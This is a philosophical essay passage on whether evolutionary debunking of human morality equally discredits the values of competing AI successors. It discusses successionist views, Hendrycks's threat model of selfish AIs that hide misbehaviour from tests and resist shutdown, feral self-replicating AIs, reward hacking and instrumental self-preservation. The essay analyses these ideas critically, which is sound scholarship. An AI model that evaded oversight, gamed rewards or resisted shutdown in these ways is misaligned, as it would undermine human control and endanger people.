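This doesn't help Anna. She said that the successors' values have as good a claim to the future as ours, but a bare replicator has no view about what is good that she could defer to. If she insists that human values are also only bare goals, then debunking has nothing to undermine in them either, and she has to give up her original complaint.

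Debunking applies equally to both sides, then, only if AI agents hold moral beliefs, or something like them. There is some evidence that current language models do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a simple linear method could detect moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty) in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The signal was clearest in the middle layers. This suggests that models represent moral categories internally rather than merely producing moral words. But a historian can represent the Vikings' moral code without believing any of it, and the method may be unable to distinguish a model that holds a moral view from one that only tracks other people's views.

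*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people, a hypothesis it calls "moral ventriloquism". It tests this with a scale of stages in moral reasoning, on which most human adults reach stage 4. If models had learned to reason morally, their answers should vary with context, move up the scale as models get larger and settle near stage 4. Instead, the answers cluster at the top whatever the model's size. This is reasonable evidence that the wording of a model's moral explanations comes from its training. It is weaker evidence about belief, since a machine might come to hold moral beliefs in a way that no child does.

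Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a moral belief. Strong internalists, whom Dung discusses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone without hesitation, strong internalists will say that it never made a genuine moral judgement. Their opponents can say that it made one but wasn't motivated by it. So the same AI might count as a bare replicator on one theory and as having debunkable beliefs on the other.

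### Successionists who don't argue from origins

Many successionists never mention evolution, and Ben hasn't answered them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay on Richard Sutton, who asks why an AI that became smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful if it could. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Here Sutton denies that humans have a special status, but he doesn't claim that evolution has discredited their values. Answering him would require arguing about whether intelligence gives anyone a right to rule.

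An argument from welfare is similar. Suppose someone expects AI successors to include a trillion minds with wonderful lives, while humanity could manage ten billion with mixed lives. She thinks the greater total happiness would be better, whether or not competition produced the happy minds. Ben can ask whether the machines would feel anything, or whether it is right to replace people to increase the total, but the parity argument gives him no objection.

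Anna can't easily combine either argument with her own, however, because each relies on a human evaluative belief, either that happiness matters or that intelligence deserves power. If she holds that evolution has removed the justification for such beliefs, she can't use one of them to recommend the successors unless she first shows that it is among the exceptions that premise 1 allows. A successionist who never argued from origins does not have this problem.

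### Arguments that look similar

The parity argument concerns the values that Anna proposes to defer to, not Anna herself, so it isn't a tu quoque, a retort that the accuser is guilty of the same thing. Ben would be making that kind of retort if he told Anna that she favours the successors only because the idea soothes people who build AI, an explanation borrowed from *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Even if he were right about her, human morality could still be as accidental as she says. The parity argument would have the same force if she were a committed defender of humanity who was only testing the case against it.

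The parity argument resembles a partners-in-guilt argument, whose conclusion is that a charge against one thing applies equally to another. That conclusion leaves open whether the charge is true of both or of neither.

Another related idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including us, into them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't depend on where a mind's goals come from or whether anyone is justified in holding them. If a programmer wrote the paperclip goal by hand, the machine would still illustrate the thesis, but its goal would not be a selected AI value.

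Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine that reasoned better than we do about everything else should also reason better about ethics, and so could see that making paperclips isn't worth such devotion. If they are right, Anna might have the independent reason she needs, because very intelligent successors could correct whatever competition had done to their values. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, and that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care what they recommend. If it wanted to make paperclips, it would normally have no motive to adopt better goals, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. If Dung is right, Anna may have good reason to consult such a machine about ethics, but not to let it run the world.

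Humans and AI successors might well disagree about morality, but the parity argument would work just as well if they agreed. If competition happened to give AI agents a devotion to fairness like ours, both sides would still have got it from a process that didn't select for moral truth. The argument is therefore different from the view, held by some philosophers, that disagreement with a thinker as capable as yourself should make you less confident. Disagreement can even count against the debunker. *Disagreement and Doubts About Darwinian Debunking* treats the variety of moral norms as a reason to doubt premise 2.

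### Is there a right set of values to give an AI?

Dale and Saad's 2024 paper is the closest published work to the parity argument. They ask how evolutionary debunking affects the alignment problem, the problem of aligning AI systems with appropriate values. They say that earlier writing on alignment had not discussed debunking. Most technical proposals assume that the appropriate values are human preferences in some form. Dale and Saad find this far from obvious, since some humans are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor.

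They then consider what they call the "Ambitious EDA" (evolutionary debunking argument). It says that our values are a product of evolution, which was not tracking truths about what is good or right, so our values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". If the argument is sound, we can't make even a reasonable guess at the correct values, and the alignment problem has no solution that we could find. Replacing our present values with corrected ones doesn't help, because the argument denies that we could know of any way to get from our present values to even roughly correct ones.

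The argument's conclusion is too strong as it stands, because undermining a value doesn't show that it is mistaken. To show that, the debunker needs something like Street's point about luck. But the weaker claim that the value is unsupported is troubling enough for somebody who has to choose an AI's values and learns that she has no grounds for any of the candidates.

Dale and Saad illustrate this with an engineer whose values happen to be correct but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that the Ambitious EDA is sound. While building an AI, she reviews this evidence and concludes that the argument debunks her values. They think it would be odd to say that she should still give the AI those values. If so, a debunking argument can cause trouble for alignment even when it is unsound.

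An obvious response is to give the AI an indirect target. Instead of telling it to be kind or to maximise happiness, the engineer tells it to act on the true moral theory, whatever that is. Dale and Saad reply that the engineer still has to judge that this is the right instruction, and that this judgement is open to the same suspicion as her others. Their reply may not be decisive, because "we should act on the true moral theory" is arguably close to true by definition and so doesn't depend on evolved intuitions. But the AI would still have to find the true theory, and if it worked mainly from human moral judgements, the original problem would return.

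They don't endorse the Ambitious EDA. They think arguments against all our values at once pose the clearest threat to alignment but are arguably the least plausible. When an argument would require us to discard a very large share of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. They also discuss arguments against particular values and how to act under moral uncertainty.

Even if the Ambitious EDA succeeded and nobody could say which values an AI ought to have, Anna could not conclude that we may as well let competition decide. Letting competition decide is also a choice, and recommending it requires the judgement that the winners' values will be good enough. That judgement is no safer from debunking than the engineer's judgements. Builders of a "worthy successor" would have the same problem, because they need some idea of what would make a successor worthy.

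Dale and Saad come closest to Ben's reasoning when they consider training AIs to respond to debunking arguments. Such an AI might ask where its own values came from. It would know that humans helped choose them, that natural selection shaped humans, and that humans often influence each other's values in ways that have little to do with truth. It might then reject those values, as children sometimes reject a strict religious upbringing once they decide that their parents put undue pressure on them.

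However, Dale and Saad do not make the parity argument. This AI rejects values that people gave it on purpose, whereas premise 3 is about values that spread through competition among AI agents. They ask what debunking means for people trying to align AI, not whether someone who thinks evolution has discredited human values should prefer the values of AI successors.

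## Whether AI values would have the same kind of origin

According to premise 3 of the parity argument, selection for something other than moral truth would shape selected AI values. But successors might not get all their values from competition among AI agents. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train it to behave as they want. One system could have values from all three sources. An assistant might pick up its ideas about fairness from novels and court reports, refuse to help with fraud because its developer trained it to, and flatter its users because customers dropped its blunter rivals.

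A debunker wants to know whether a process keeps values because they are true. Two origins can be alike in this respect even if they differ in many others. So for each source of an AI's values, Ben has to say what determines which values the AI ends up with, and whether moral truth plays any part.

### Competition among agents

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would favour selfish AIs. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does not intend to harm the ant, but the behaviour spreads because flukes that do this leave more offspring.

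Hendrycks compares an AI agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also commit crimes when they would be profitable and nobody would notice. If it earns more, other firms will copy it. He thinks competition would also favour agents that only appear useful, and agents that a business would find hard to switch off.

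Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases would make AIs kind to people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and humans may have as little to offer AIs as ravens have to offer us. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would not favour helping humans, whose relatedness to an AI would be about zero, compared with 1 for its exact copy. Groups that cooperate may beat groups that don't, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans who could not contribute. So he expects AIs to cooperate with one another and compete with us.

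His further claim, that fitness might displace every other value, assumes that AIs can edit their own values. Suppose one such AI cares about both beauty and spreading, and devotes a twentieth of its computing power to beauty. A rival that cares only about spreading uses that twentieth to make more copies of itself. After enough rounds of copying, AIs like the rival will crowd out those that care about beauty or anything else that takes resources away from copying.

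Evolution did not make most people want as many descendants as possible. It gave them a liking for sweet things and a love of their children, which usually led to more descendants anyway. The AIs that Hendrycks describes would value their own spread, so their values would be very different from ours. But those values would have the same kind of origin, because the agents would value their own spread only because agents that valued it spread, regardless of whether spreading is good. Ben therefore has the direct parity he needs for values that come from competition.

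### Wild selection or breeding

Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich object that Hendrycks relies on two senses of "natural selection". In the minimal sense, anything that meets Lewontin's three conditions counts, including dog breeding. In the other sense, selection is blind, and only blind selection can be expected to produce selfish creatures. They follow biologists in calling animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By this test, cocker spaniels are domesticated, but most house cats are not, because they choose their own mates. AI systems also count as domesticated, at least so far.

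They don't think fierce competition between companies makes selection blind. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records and regulators enforce standards. They concede that AI can go wrong in more ways than an aircraft can, and that engineers understand much less about how it works. But breeders bred crops and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, although their crops occasionally turned poisonous. "Domesticated" doesn't mean safe either, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill.

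A calculation shows how much control people would need. In the earlier example, some of a company's agents have a habit of acquiring more computing power than they need, which gets them copied 10 per cent more often in each round. If the company also finds and retrains a share c of these agents each round, then while the habit is rare, the ratio of agents with it to agents without it changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − c) per round. If the company retrains more than one in eleven, this factor is below 1 and the habit dies out. If it retrains only one in twenty, the habit spreads until about 45 per cent of the agents have it, and stays at that level.

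Boudry and Friederich are in effect betting that developers will catch enough selfish behavior in AI agents. Hendrycks expects selection to make this harder, because agents that hide such behavior during tests will leave more copies. He compares them to the Volkswagen cars whose software cut emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent needs selfish motives before it would want to deceive its developers, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This reply works against planned deception, but selection doesn't require a plan. If some agents' selfish behavior happens to show up less in tests, developers will keep more of those agents. Developers might still notice and correct this gradual change once it became large enough.

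If Boudry and Friederich are right, someone selects AIs for a purpose, whereas evolution had no purpose. But that purpose need not involve moral truth. A breeder keeps friendly dogs because she likes them, and a company keeps the agents that customers pay for. Even a company that wanted its AIs to have the correct moral values would be in the position of Dale and Saad's engineer, whose own judgements are under suspicion.

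Human values may also come from a mix of blind selection and deliberate choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have increasingly taken charge of their own traditions, for instance by codifying laws that once developed without much planning.

They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning AIs that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. They expect such AIs to seek dominance and to resist anyone who tries to switch them off. They disagree with him about how likely AIs are to go feral. Ben's premise 3 would plainly be true of the values of feral AIs.

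### How competition can make agents kind

People also came out of a long competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge argues that this competition is why they are as kind as they are. A group that cooperates beats the same number of people fighting alone, so selection favoured affection and friendship. It also favoured anger at cheats, because cooperation collapses if cheating goes unpunished. Societies later turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour, and taught them to each generation.

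Millidge doubts that intense competition must erase every value but fitness. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. He thinks a world of many competing AIs might likewise keep a variety of minds, some with values we would recognise.

But he says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings. Suppose two traders can each deal fairly or cheat. If both deal fairly, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. When they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose they meet again after each deal with probability w, and a trader who is cheated never deals fairly with the cheat again. Fair dealing then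 brings each of them an expected total of 3/(1 − w), while cheating at the start brings 5 + w/(1 − w). Fair dealing does at least as well if w is at least one half. This requires traders who remember each other, and he adds in the talk that reputation and good communication also help.

The traders must also have roughly equal power, since one who could rob all the others would have no need to trade. They must have something to gain from trading, and their ability to calculate must be limited. People can't work out every time whether a theft would go unpunished, so they adopt general rules such as "don't steal". Millidge thinks many of our moral values are rules of this sort.

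AIs might not meet some of these conditions. One AI might become far more powerful than its rivals, although it would still have to fear an alliance unless it was stronger than all of them together. Two AIs might merge instead of trading. If AIs could read each other's internal states, cheating might become impossible, and they would have no use for values that deter it. They might also have enough computing power to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them. But AIs with long memories and long futures would have more reason than humans to cooperate, if they wanted things they could trade. An AI that cared only about paperclips, for example, might have little to offer one that cared only about staplers.

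One reader objected that behaving like a friend while it is useful is different from caring about a friend for her own sake. An agent that cooperates only because it has calculated that cooperation benefits it will stop as soon as the calculation changes. Another reader pointed out that human kindness evolved among people of similar power, and that other animals have received little of it. These are good reasons to doubt that competition would make AIs kind to us, but they don't show that it would shape AIs' values differently from ours. If AIs became kind or ruthless, it would be because that trait benefited them, as kindness benefited our ancestors.

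An AI that calculated everything, however, might behave honestly for a thousand years without believing that honesty is right. Like the flytrap, it would then have no moral beliefs for debunking to undermine or for Anna to defer to.

### Would a moral AI find buyers?

Hendrycks's comparison of the two agents counts a rule against crime only as a loss of options. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, start from the fact that a rule can also win trust if other people can see it. In their model, pairs of strangers meet once to play the trading game above, and each person sends an AI to act for them. Some people are selfish. Others, the "conditional cooperators", get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides deal fairly, so they deal fairly if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Without AI, if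 fewer than half of people are conditional cooperators, everyone cheats and gets 1.

Now everyone chooses between an unconstrained AI and a "moral AI" that can only deal fairly, and each trader can see which AI the other has chosen. Selfish people never choose the moral AI. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 per cent of those cooperators choose it, and the rest deal fairly with anyone who has it. The moral AI therefore creates cooperation where there was none. But selfish people cheat everyone they meet who has a moral AI, and earn 1.8 on average, against 1.16 for the conditional cooperators.

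The model assumes that a type becomes more common if it earns more. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards a sixth, and the share of people using the moral AI falls to zero. The outcome can be better if people may refuse to deal with strangers after seeing which AI the strangers use. Everyone can then use the moral AI and refuse anyone who doesn't, so that both types earn 3 and selection no longer favours either. But the model also allows outcomes in which selfish people still earn more, and none in which conditional cooperators do.

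Selection in the model changes the human population. The moral AI is a tool with only one possible action and needn't have any values, so the result is not evidence about the values that competing AIs would come to have. It bears on premise 3 because competition among the human breeders could change which AIs they want. If human preferences spread according to their payoffs, then even AIs that people choose deliberately could end up with values that spread for that reason. Real preferences also change through argument and upbringing, which the model leaves out.

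### What developers pass on

Developers also give AI systems values on purpose, and Ao and Wu note that companies do this in different ways. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, users can adjust some behaviour but cannot change the "hard constraints", while xAI emphasises user control within legal and safety limits. If a company decides that its AI must never help with certain crimes, the AI's refusal did not come from a contest among agents, so premise 3, as it stands, doesn't cover it.

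Ben needs a different premise for this case. Suppose you never took the pill that makes people believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and you believe it only because a friend told you. Then you find out that your friend took the pill. Your own mind is working perfectly well, but you have lost your reason for the belief. Similarly, if evolution removed the justification for the developers' moral beliefs, an AI that got its values from those developers is no better off. Ben can put it this way:

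3a. Copying values from people passes on whatever is wrong with the origin of those values, unless the copying includes an independent check.

If 3a replaces 3, he can reach the same modest conclusion about the values AIs get from people. The evolutionary origin of human values gives Anna no reason to defer to them.

Training can add faults of its own. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to earn as much reward as possible on a measure its developers chose, and that measure may not capture what they wanted. Hendrycks describes an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle, hitting the same three targets while crashing into other boats and catching fire. He also warns that people trying to reward an AI for true answers can only reward answers they believe are true. In ethics, an AI trained this way would learn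 to say what its trainers approve of, whether or not they are right.

Hendrycks points out that if someone had built advanced AI in the 1960s, its objectives would have reflected the racist, sexist and anti-gay views common then, and he expects today's norms to have serious flaws too. Anna might reply that careful developers would pass on only the best human values. They might leave out the preference for one's own group, for example, which is roughly what Dietrich hopes for. But the developers, like Dietrich, would be using a human standard to judge this preference a fault. If that standard is sound, then at least one human value isn't discredited by its evolutionary origin, and Anna can't dismiss human morality as a whole.

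This also answers the earlier difficulty about AI values that careful people designed and competition only slightly altered. The part that competition didn't alter came from the designers, so it still has some evolutionary influence. Perhaps the designers could choose the human values that evolution influenced least, but then Anna would have reason to recommend those values to humans as well as to AIs.

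### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen thinks that today's AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". He describes inherent values as an animal's internal stand-ins for natural selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors evolved a dislike of bitter tastes, and so avoids poison that might have killed it. Living things need such values because they die if they stop maintaining themselves. An AI does nothing to keep itself running. Data centre staff maintain its electricity supply, and people select it for its usefulness to them.

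On his account, a language model gets its preferences largely by learning to predict text. If it completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will probably choose words such as "morally wrong", because people usually continue such sentences that way. Authors mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, and few publish plans for murder. Developers then adjust the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer.

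Such values fall outside premise 3, but Heylighen's account of them supports 3a. Training on text makes a model good at predicting what people say about killing, and it would do so equally well if what they said were false. If evolution gave the writers a bias towards their own group, the model will learn that bias from their writing, along with their more considered objections to it. Heylighen's point about acceptable writing also means that a model learns more from the values people profess in public than from those they act on. A debunker can use premise 2 to explain where the professed values came from.

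If an AI got all its values from human writing, Anna would also have less to defend, because its values would be much the same as ours. She argued for deferring to successors whose values differ from ours. Premise 3 covers differences that come from competition, and 3a covers those that come from developers' choices.

Heylighen's claim is about present and foreseeable AI systems, and it is open to dispute. Some writers argue that AIs would try to preserve themselves even if nobody had selected them for it, because an agent can hardly achieve any goal once it is switched off. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as a separate question, and Heylighen rejects it. If the argument is right, an AI might acquire a goal that neither competition nor any human gave it. But the AI would have that goal because it was useful for its other goals, and usefulness is no more a sign of moral truth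 here than it was for our ancestors.

### Whether reflection could correct the values

Anna might say that none of this matters in the long run, because very intelligent successors would think about their values and correct them. Boudry and Friederich give her some support, since they expect superintelligent AIs to direct their own development by explicit criteria, so that even AIs outside human control need not evolve blindly. But the AIs would have to get those criteria from somewhere. If competition has left an agent with the sole aim of acquiring computing power, and it can redesign itself, it will use its foresight to get better at acquiring computing power.

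Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. He considers the objection that people do change their deepest goals. He replies that our deepest goals may be drives such as those for food and air, which we don't revise either. He also points out that a reward function determines the goals of many AI systems, and that engineers can train a system to be excellent at pursuing almost any reward, so how well a system reasons doesn't determine what it aims at. He leaves open whether this would also hold for systems trained to solve a very wide range of real problems, or for systems that learn in other ways.

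Dung's argument is strongest against an AI with a single goal. A language model that has learned many values from human writing is in a position more like ours, since it could notice that a preference for one group conflicts with its belief in fairness, and might then give up the preference. Street's objection to human reflection would apply here too, because the model would be testing some inherited values against others.

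Competition could also discourage reflection. Thinking about ethics takes time and computing power, and on Hendrycks's account an AI that reasoned its way to caring about something other than fitness would lose ground to AIs that had not. A human tribe that reasoned its way to pacifism would have been at a similar disadvantage against its neighbours.

Hendrycks lists three assumptions behind the hope that intelligence would make AIs both moral and safe for us: reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths would be good for humans, and AIs that knew them would act on them. Anna doesn't need the second assumption, because she would presumably accept a moral truth that required humanity to step aside. She does need the first, but if reason can discover moral truths, humans can use it too, so their values may have more support than evolution alone could give them. If moral reasoning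 can only make inherited values more consistent, that is all it can do for an AI, however intelligent.

She could still argue that some moral truths are beyond human reasoning but within reach of a superintelligence, as some mathematical proofs may be. But she would then also need Hendrycks's third assumption, which Dung's argument gives her reason to doubt.

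## Partners in guilt

The parity argument leaves open whether both human values and selected AI values are discredited or neither is. Philosophers often make arguments of this form, and usually call them "companions in guilt" arguments.

The phrase comes from J. L. Mackie, who defended a moral error theory in 1977. He held that moral judgements try to state facts about right and wrong, but that there are no such facts, so they are systematically mistaken. He suggested that his opponents' best move would be "to look for companions in guilt", meaning some respectable subject with the same supposedly suspicious features as ethics.

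Cowie and Rowland give a simple example in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on this strategy. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and some creationists at about 6,000, and neither side concludes that the earth has no age. So disagreement alone can't show that there are no moral facts.

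The argument has two premises. The first is the parity premise, which Cowie and Rowland call the companionship claim: an objection to one subject would apply equally to another. The second is that nobody could reasonably give up the other subject. If both premises are true, the objection to the first subject fails, but we can't tell from them where it went wrong.

Someone who accepts only the parity premise can also reason the other way and reject both moral facts and mathematics. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that the case against moral facts is sound and 95 per cent sure that mathematics is in good order. She then becomes certain that if the case is sound, mathematics is not in good order. Two claims that can't both be true can't have probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, so she must give up at least 75 points between them. She could keep her confidence in mathematics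 and drop to 5 per cent on the case against moral facts, or keep her confidence in that case and drop to 20 per cent on mathematics. Most people would keep their confidence in mathematics, because they have better reasons to trust it than to trust a philosopher's argument.

### Two suspects and no innocent party

Suppose a detective suspects a gardener of burglary because he has red mud on his boots. If the vicar has the same mud on hers, and eighty people saw her leading a service at the time of the burglary, the mud proves very little. But if the gardener can only point out that the chauffeur, another suspect, has the same mud, he hasn't helped his case.

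Anna already thinks evolutionary debunking discredits human values, so the premise that selected AI values are on a par with them only implies that those AI values are discredited too. To defend human values by parity, Ben would need a set of selected AI values that Anna already accepts as being in good standing. She does defend the successors' values, but only by saying that their claim is as good as ours.

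Someone else might start from human values. If she is certain that kindness is good, she can conclude that coming out of a long competition doesn't by itself discredit a value, whether a human's or an AI's. But this conclusion rests on her certainty about kindness, which Anna doesn't share, and not on the comparison with AI. It also answers only one objection to an AI's values, because an AI that cares about nothing but copying itself would be just as dangerous even if the origin of its values didn't discredit them.

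Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, builds this requirement into his definition. The companion's credentials must not be in comparable doubt, so he excludes, for example, a defence of ethics that compares it with religious claims about an infinitely powerful legislator. By this definition, Ben's pairing of human and AI values is not a companions-in-guilt argument. Lillehammer says that the definition is partly stipulated, but it picks out the arguments that could vindicate the beliefs under attack. To make such an argument, Ben needs a third set of beliefs that selection also shaped and that Anna can't give up.

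### What a partner has to share

Eyesight is not a good partner in guilt for morality, even though natural selection gave us both our eyes and our moral feelings, and nobody thinks we should stop trusting our eyes. As Koon (2021) explains in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, selection favoured eyes because they gave their owners accurate information about food and predators, so the debunker's charge doesn't apply to them.

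Lillehammer illustrates how such comparisons fail. Suppose you refuse to believe in "girds", silvery birds that weigh about 500 grams and have gills. Pointing out that some vegetables weigh 500 grams, or that many fish are silvery, won't persuade you. Nor will pointing out that fish have gills, even though the gills are what bothered you, because gills are puzzling only in a creature that lives in the air. Similarly, an origin in natural selection is puzzling only where selection did not tend to favour true beliefs.

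Koon also describes a hypothetical case that does match human morality in the relevant respect. Explorers meet an alien people, the Transarcturians, who are much like us except that they never enter certain large regions of their planet. Their ambassador explains that the regions are forbidden, and thinks this obvious. The explorers find lead deposits there and work out that the lead used to be radioactive thorium. The radiation would have caused mutations in eggs and sperm, so selection favoured an aversion to these places, which the aliens experience as an obligation to stay out. Their philosophers argue about whether to minimise the total time everyone spends in the regions or to weigh the duty to stay out against other duties.

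Koon thinks that once the aliens hear this explanation, they are no longer justified in believing that the zones are forbidden, at least if they think of the prohibition as a fact independent of their attitudes. Few readers will disagree, partly because we have nothing at stake. AI agents could likewise treat a server as forbidden because a company once deleted every agent that used it, and go on doing so long after everyone at the company had forgotten why.

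A defender of human morality can reply that kindness, unlike staying out of the zones, relieves suffering. Koon would count this as another judgment of our evolved moral sense. Either way, nobody is inclined to think the aliens' values escape debunking, so the aliens can't help Ben find an innocent partner.

### Standards of evidence

Debunkers rely on some evaluative beliefs too. Koon's principle about evidence of unreliability, for example, is a claim about what people ought to believe, and selection may have influenced which such claims seem obvious to us. Vavova, Levy and Levy, and the philosopher Selim Berker have all raised versions of the objection that evolutionary debunking therefore undermines itself. If selection discredits our moral beliefs, it also discredits our standards of evidence, and the debunker loses a premise she needs.

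The best-known argument with this partner is older than the objection and doesn't mention evolution. Terence Cuneo published it in 2007, and Fletcher (2009), in *Uneasy Companions*, reproduces its core:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about things like what we have reason to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first step by arguing that both kinds of fact give us reasons regardless of what we want. If you have seen a blood test showing that you are ill, you have reason to believe it, however much you want to be well. He supports the second step by arguing that someone who denied it couldn't say that anybody had a reason to agree with her, or that any belief was better justified than any other.

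Fletcher thinks Cuneo slightly overstates this person's difficulty. She can say that there is evidence for her view and still deny that evidence gives anyone a reason to believe it. Smoke would be a sign of fire even if nobody ought to believe anything. Fletcher also suggests two reasons why norms of reasoning might not help defend ethics. First, moral norms differ widely between cultures, whereas it is hard even to imagine a coherent set of norms of reasoning fundamentally unlike ours. Second, norms of reasoning might turn out to be a branch of ethics, in which case any doubts about ethics would extend to them.

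Street accepts the partnership and concludes that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too. Berker writes in a seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), that she does so "rather heroically". The handout uses the moon to separate two claims. One is that the moon's lack of water and of a habitable environment makes it more likely that there is no intelligent life there. The further claim is that, because of this, the lack of water is a *reason to believe* that there is none.

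Street argues that this further claim isn't independent of our attitudes. On the account of belief she considers, having a belief partly consists in treating whatever bears on its truth as a reason for or against it. If a man says that there is intelligent life on the moon but counts only amusing considerations as reasons to think so, then on this account he doesn't believe it. Street infers that nobody can be badly wrong about evidence giving us reasons, because anyone that wrong would no longer have beliefs. A realist who rejects this account of belief faces Street's original dilemma again, and has to explain how selection led us to the independent truths about reasons.

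Berker thinks the inference fails. The man may have no real belief about life on the moon, but he could still have one about reasons. He could weigh the arguments seriously and decide that the lack of water is no reason to think the moon lifeless. That belief would be genuine but mistaken, so it is possible to be wrong about reasons.

If Street is right about belief, her account also applies to AI agents. An agent that chose its statements only by how well customers received them would not believe them, and an agent that had beliefs would have to share at least our habit of treating evidence as a reason for belief. Nothing comparable would force it to share our moral values. Humans and AIs could then have much more common ground in arguments about physics than in arguments about who should run the world.

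Anna might want to follow Street, since that would let her keep using standards of evidence while she debunks morality. But if she says that reasons for belief depend on the attitudes of believers, it is natural to say that reasons for action depend on the attitudes of agents. She would then hold a stance-dependent view and lose her complaint about human values. She might do better with Joyce's view, which Cowie and Rowland summarise, that the two cases differ. People want true beliefs, and following the evidence is how to get them, so standards of evidence may be no more mysterious than advice about how to win at chess. Joyce doesn't think one can plausibly explain morality this way.

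### Koon's reply for the debunker

Koon answers the self-undermining objection in three ways. First, he says that nobody has shown that the cases of morality and reasoning are alike. Scientists have a fairly good idea of why moral instincts evolved, but know almost nothing about why norms of reasoning did. He doesn't want to rely on this difference, because scientists may yet learn why those norms evolved. Perhaps the norms helped our ancestors form true beliefs about the world, or helped members of a tribe agree with one another. Selection would not have favoured true beliefs about the norms themselves in either case.

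The difference between these two stories matters more than Koon allows. If selection favoured our habits of inference because they led to true beliefs about lions and rivers, then those habits were selected for accuracy in a way our moral beliefs never were. Street's *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* opens with W. V. Quine's joke that creatures whose inductions always go wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Competition among AI agents could favour accurate reasoning, or it could favour reasoning that merely persuades. A trading agent that always expected prices to do the opposite of what the evidence suggested would soon go broke. But an agent that wrote reports nobody could check might do well by reasoning in whatever way its readers found convincing.

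Second, Koon thinks the objection proves too much. He imagines Eric, who has just made up his mind about several hard moral questions when he learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, a drug that secretly distorts all judgements about what one ought to do or believe. Eric sensibly decides to drop his new moral opinions. But the objection implies that he should keep them, because the drug also casts doubt on his judgement that he ought to drop them. Koon thinks this is absurd. Doubting that judgement gives Eric no reason to trust his moral opinions again. He ought to suspend judgement about all of it, even though he can't be confident that he ought to.

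This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that our moral beliefs will be restored if the debunker loses her standards of evidence. It works less well against an argument for acquittal. Eric learns from the label on his bottle that the drug distorts his judgement, and he has no independent reason to think the label is wrong. We have no comparable reason to think that natural selection ruined our standards of evidence, which we trust about as firmly as we trust anything. So if the debunking argument implied that we couldn't trust them, we could reasonably suspect the argument.

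Koon's third answer is that debunking threatens standards of evidence only if they describe facts independent of our minds, and most debunkers don't think they do. Of the two best-known debunkers, Street doesn't hold that view and Joyce hasn't committed himself. Koon therefore thinks the partners-in-guilt objection applies only to people who are realists about evidence and debunkers about morality. He accepts that the two kinds of realism are closely linked, but thinks this helps the moral realist very little and mostly endangers realism about evidence. He says he doesn't have space to defend this last claim. According to Koon, Berker argues in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014) that even the belief that moral facts depend on our attitudes is open to a parallel debunking argument. Koon replies that nobody knows which psychological faculties produce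 that belief or what, if anything, they evolved to do.

None of this lets Anna discredit human values while sparing the AI's. If the standards of evidence aren't discredited and are like moral beliefs in the relevant respect, her charge against human values fails. If they aren't like moral beliefs, we can't use them to defend human values or the AI's. If we are in Eric's predicament, she has to suspend judgement about AI successors too.

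### Mathematics

Mathematical facts seem as remote from natural selection as moral facts, since numbers don't physically affect organisms. Justin Clarke-Doane argues in "Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge" (2012) that the evolutionary challenge applies to mathematical realism as much as to moral realism. Many philosophers disagree. Joyce, for example, thinks mathematical beliefs helped our ancestors only because they were true.

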